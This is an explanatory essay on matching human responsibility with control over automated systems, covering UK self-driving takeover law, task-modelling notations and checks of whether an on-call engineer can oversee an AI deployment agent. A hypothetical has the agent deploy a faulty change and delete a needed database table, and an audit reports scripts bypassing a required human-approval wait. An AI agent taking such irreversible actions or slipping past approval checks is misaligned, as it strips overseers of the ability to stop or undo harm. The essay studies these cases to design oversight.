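If a car has to be able to ask the user to take over, the government must set requirements for that request. These must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that users, including those with disabilities, can perceive the request and have enough time to prepare and take control, and that the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime, alerts them when the time runs out, and deals safely with the situation if they have not responded.

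If regulations set the handover period at ten seconds, a car at 70 miles per hour would have to drive itself safely for another 313 metres. The one-fifth of a second the Tempe operator got would be too short.

Once the period ends, the user can again be liable for how the car drives, but not for an offence that results from the car failing to deal safely with a user who has not taken over. The Act also protects a user who takes over too late to prevent harm. If the car steers towards a cyclist and the user grabs the wheel half a second before the collision, the user is still immune provided that the collision results from what the car did and the user drove as well as could reasonably be expected.

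A user charged with a crime must prove that the self-driving feature was on and that no takeover period had expired. This could be difficult because the evidence will often be in the car's records, much as the evidence about Horizon was in the Post Office's and Fujitsu's records. The government may require companies to collect data and share it with public authorities or private businesses such as insurers, and the user would need the same data.

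How much help users get depends on regulations that specify these duties. The law firm Shoosmiths calls the Act "light on detail" and expects it to need several sets of regulations. The sections protecting the user were not yet in force in the August 2024 version of the Act.

### Marking authority and responsibility on each task

A law can require enough time or support, but designers have to work out what that means for a particular job. Bouzekri and colleagues offer a way to do this with HAMSTERS, a notation that breaks a goal into a tree of smaller tasks. Their method works as follows:

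1. Draw separate trees for the person's and the machine's roles, with tasks such as seeing, remembering, deciding and clicking. These show who performs each function.
2. Connect the trees with events. For example, when the machine displays a choice, an arrow leads to the person's task of reading it.
3. Draw another diagram of the order in which the trees start and finish.
4. Put a crown on each task that gives someone the right to make a decision.
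5. Put a pair of scales on each task that sets the expected result or affects the actual result, and connect the task to that result.
6. Compare the two results and trace any difference back to the tasks that could have caused it.

The crown stands for permission, and the scales mainly indicate causal responsibility. The designer therefore has to record separately what the person needs in order to do the task and who is accountable for it.

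Bouzekri and colleagues demonstrate the notation with the Game of 15, in which a person and a computer take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. At level 5 on the automation scale, the computer also suggests the person's moves. It displays a number, and the person can click to pick it or to see another.

The computer's tree includes displaying the numbers each side has taken, suggesting a move and processing the click. The person's tree includes reading the suggestion and the board, comparing them and deciding whether to accept. The person can also think about their own move at any time.

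Suppose the person holds 2 and 6, and the computer holds 1 and 9. The person could win immediately by taking 7, but the computer suggests 3. If the person accepts, the computer takes 5 and wins. The suggestion was supposed to help the person win, so the expected and actual results differ. A designer can trace the loss to both the bad suggestion and the click that accepted it.

Bouzekri and colleagues say that, for a confirmed suggestion, the person is responsible for confirming the right number and the software for processing it correctly. By their own rule, the task of suggesting a number should have scales too, since it also affects the result.

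The person's tree has no task for entering a number they choose themselves. If the computer never suggests 7, the person cannot take it, however well they understand the game. This is a harmless version of Woods's double-bind, and drawing the tasks makes it easy to find. The only crown in this version is on the decision about who plays first, which belongs to the person. A designer could add a button for choosing any free number and have the computer offer what Woods called informative counsel, such as a warning that the opponent needs only a 5.

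The level 1 version has the opposite problem. The person makes every decision but has to remember which numbers are gone, because the screen doesn't show them. A crown would look the same whether or not the screen showed them, so the designer would have to notice that the person is relying on memory.

Diagramming every click and glance in a hospital or an airline could take a long time. In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) propose starting with a description of the whole system. They use cognitive work analysis, which maps a system's purpose and the constraints on work in it. On the map, they mark decision points, where an agent can choose between actions, and responsibility points, where an agent identifies the consequences of a decision.

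In the airliner's descent, choosing when to start down would be a decision point, and working out whether the aircraft will then meet its altitude limits would be a responsibility point. If the computer makes the choice and the pilots have to work out the consequences, the pilots need to know about the choice while they can still change it. Identifying consequences is different from being accountable for them, so the designer would also have to record who is accountable.

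### Checking what an on-call engineer can do

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (August 2026), by Stephanie Jarmak, describes a more direct test. For each role an organisation calls accountable, the tester lists what the person can authorise, change, stop or reverse, then has them try these actions with their own login instead of an administrator's. The tester also records the information and tools the person had, and how long they had before intervening stopped making a difference. This tests the guide's four requirements (authority, access, tools and time) separately.

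Suppose a company lets an AI agent deploy changes to its payment service overnight and holds the on-call engineer accountable for any failure. The company rehearses a failure on a copy of the system. In the rehearsal, the agent deploys a faulty change and, ten minutes later, deletes an old database table that the previous version of the software needs.

| Requirement | What the rehearsal finds | Possible repair |
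| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | The engineer may cancel any deployment | None needed |
| Access | The alert reports failed payments but not which change caused them | List recent changes in the alert |
| Tools | The engineer can restore the old software but not the database | Let the engineer restore this database |
| Time | The engineer needs 14 minutes, but the agent deletes the table after 10 | Delay the deletion by a day |

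Four of the 14 minutes pass before the alert sounds. The engineer then takes three minutes to wake up and log in, five to find the faulty change and two to restore the old software. If a better alert cut the search to one minute, the total would still be ten minutes, which leaves no margin, so the company also needs to delay the deletion.

When someone is responsible for more than they can control, the guide gives the organisation two coherent options. The organisation can give that person the control they lack, or move the responsibility to whoever already has that control. Here, the team that set the agent's permissions could have prevented the immediate deletion, so it should answer for how it set them. The engineer could still answer for responding promptly to alerts.

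Jarmak recommends granting the engineer only the access that the role needs. Unrestricted access to every database would also close the gap between authority and responsibility, but it would let a tired engineer do much more damage.

The company should also test each kind of action separately. If the agent completes 200 deployments without a serious fault, its true fault rate for deployments could still be about 1.5%, and those deployments are not evidence of how safely it deletes data. Jarmak recommends that irreversible actions with serious consequences always need human approval, however well the agent has performed. The company could hold the deletion until someone approves it in the morning.

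A company policy modelled on the pilot rule would meet only the first requirement in the table. One modelled on Article 26 would also require the company to support the engineer, but would not specify that the alert must list recent changes. The UK rules on taking over suggest a stronger requirement, that the agent keep the payment service working until the engineer has had time to respond.

Even an engineer who passes all four checks may not intervene. The guide draws on a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues, which also requires that overseers be free to use their own judgement and intend to do the job. An engineer whose manager criticises every unnecessary cancellation might let a suspicious deployment continue. The company would need to change how the manager responds to cancellations, as well as the tools.

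### When an agent makes too many decisions to check

Checking whether one engineer has the necessary means does not help much if agents produce far more changes than anyone can review. *The Responsibility Vacuum* describes three options for an organisation in this position, each with a drawback.

The organisation can limit the agents to the number of decisions that people can properly check. Holding individuals responsible then remains fair, but the organisation loses much of the speed it wanted. In the earlier example, a reviewer could understand 48 changes a day while the agents produced 480. Without more reviewers, the firm would have to give up 90% of the agents' output.

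An organisation can instead make someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system. Romanchuk and Bondar note that this requires new roles and a willingness to accept some risk across the batch. The owner would also need the means to control that risk. Suppose a batch of 480 changes contains 10 faulty ones, and the owner thoroughly checks a random 48. There is about a 65% chance that the sample includes at least one faulty change, in which case the owner could stop the batch and investigate. In the other 35% of cases, the owner would release the batch without noticing any fault. Batch ownership is fairer if the organisation judges the owner on the sampling and response, and does not blame them for every fault the sample missed.

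The last option is to let the system deploy changes by itself and make the organisation liable for what happens. No individual has to pretend to have understood each change, but nobody answers for individual decisions any more. Romanchuk and Bondar also consider the necessary legal frameworks largely undeveloped. The UK's Act is one such framework, for cars, but it requires a vehicle to pass a safety test before the user gives up responsibility. A software company that chose this option without a comparable test would be accepting liability for a risk it had not measured.

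Romanchuk and Bondar argue that better agents and reviewer training can help but do not remove the need to choose. Their argument covers only actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if they go wrong, where the choice matters most.

### Demonstrations and trials in operation

Researchers have demonstrated these methods more than they have tested them in workplaces. Bouzekri and colleagues modelled different versions of one game but did not report a trial with players or designers. Their example shows that the notation can describe a design in detail, but it is still unknown whether designers who use it build safer systems. Waterson and colleagues illustrated their method with example experiments and presented their work as a starting point with open questions. Romanchuk and Bondar did not test any of their three options in an organisation.

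Jarmak's guide includes some experience from systems in use. An audit of Jarmak's own approval queue found that scripts could bypass the required wait for a person when components were missing. Another safeguard was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped blocking them when a required program was missing. These cases show that checking a control can reveal serious problems that are not apparent from its description. They do not show how common such problems are, or whether fixing them reduced accidents.

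According to the guide, there is no strong evidence for its check of responsibility against control. One of the check's two sources, the paper by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, is conceptual. The other is a 2025 study by Suryana and colleagues, who interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features and found gaps between what users expected and how the cars behaved. The interviews support asking operators what they think they control, but the study did not test whether changing a person's resources or responsibility improves the outcome.

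The pilot rule has been used the most, but its effect is hard to isolate because pilots also have training, certified equipment and air traffic control. The European duties do not apply yet, so they have no track record.

A company could test the four-part check by using it on a randomly chosen half of its on-call teams and making the resulting repairs. It could then plant faults in rehearsals for all the teams and record how often engineers stopped the faults in time and how often they cancelled a sound deployment. Serious failures are rare, so rehearsals would produce results much sooner than waiting for real ones.
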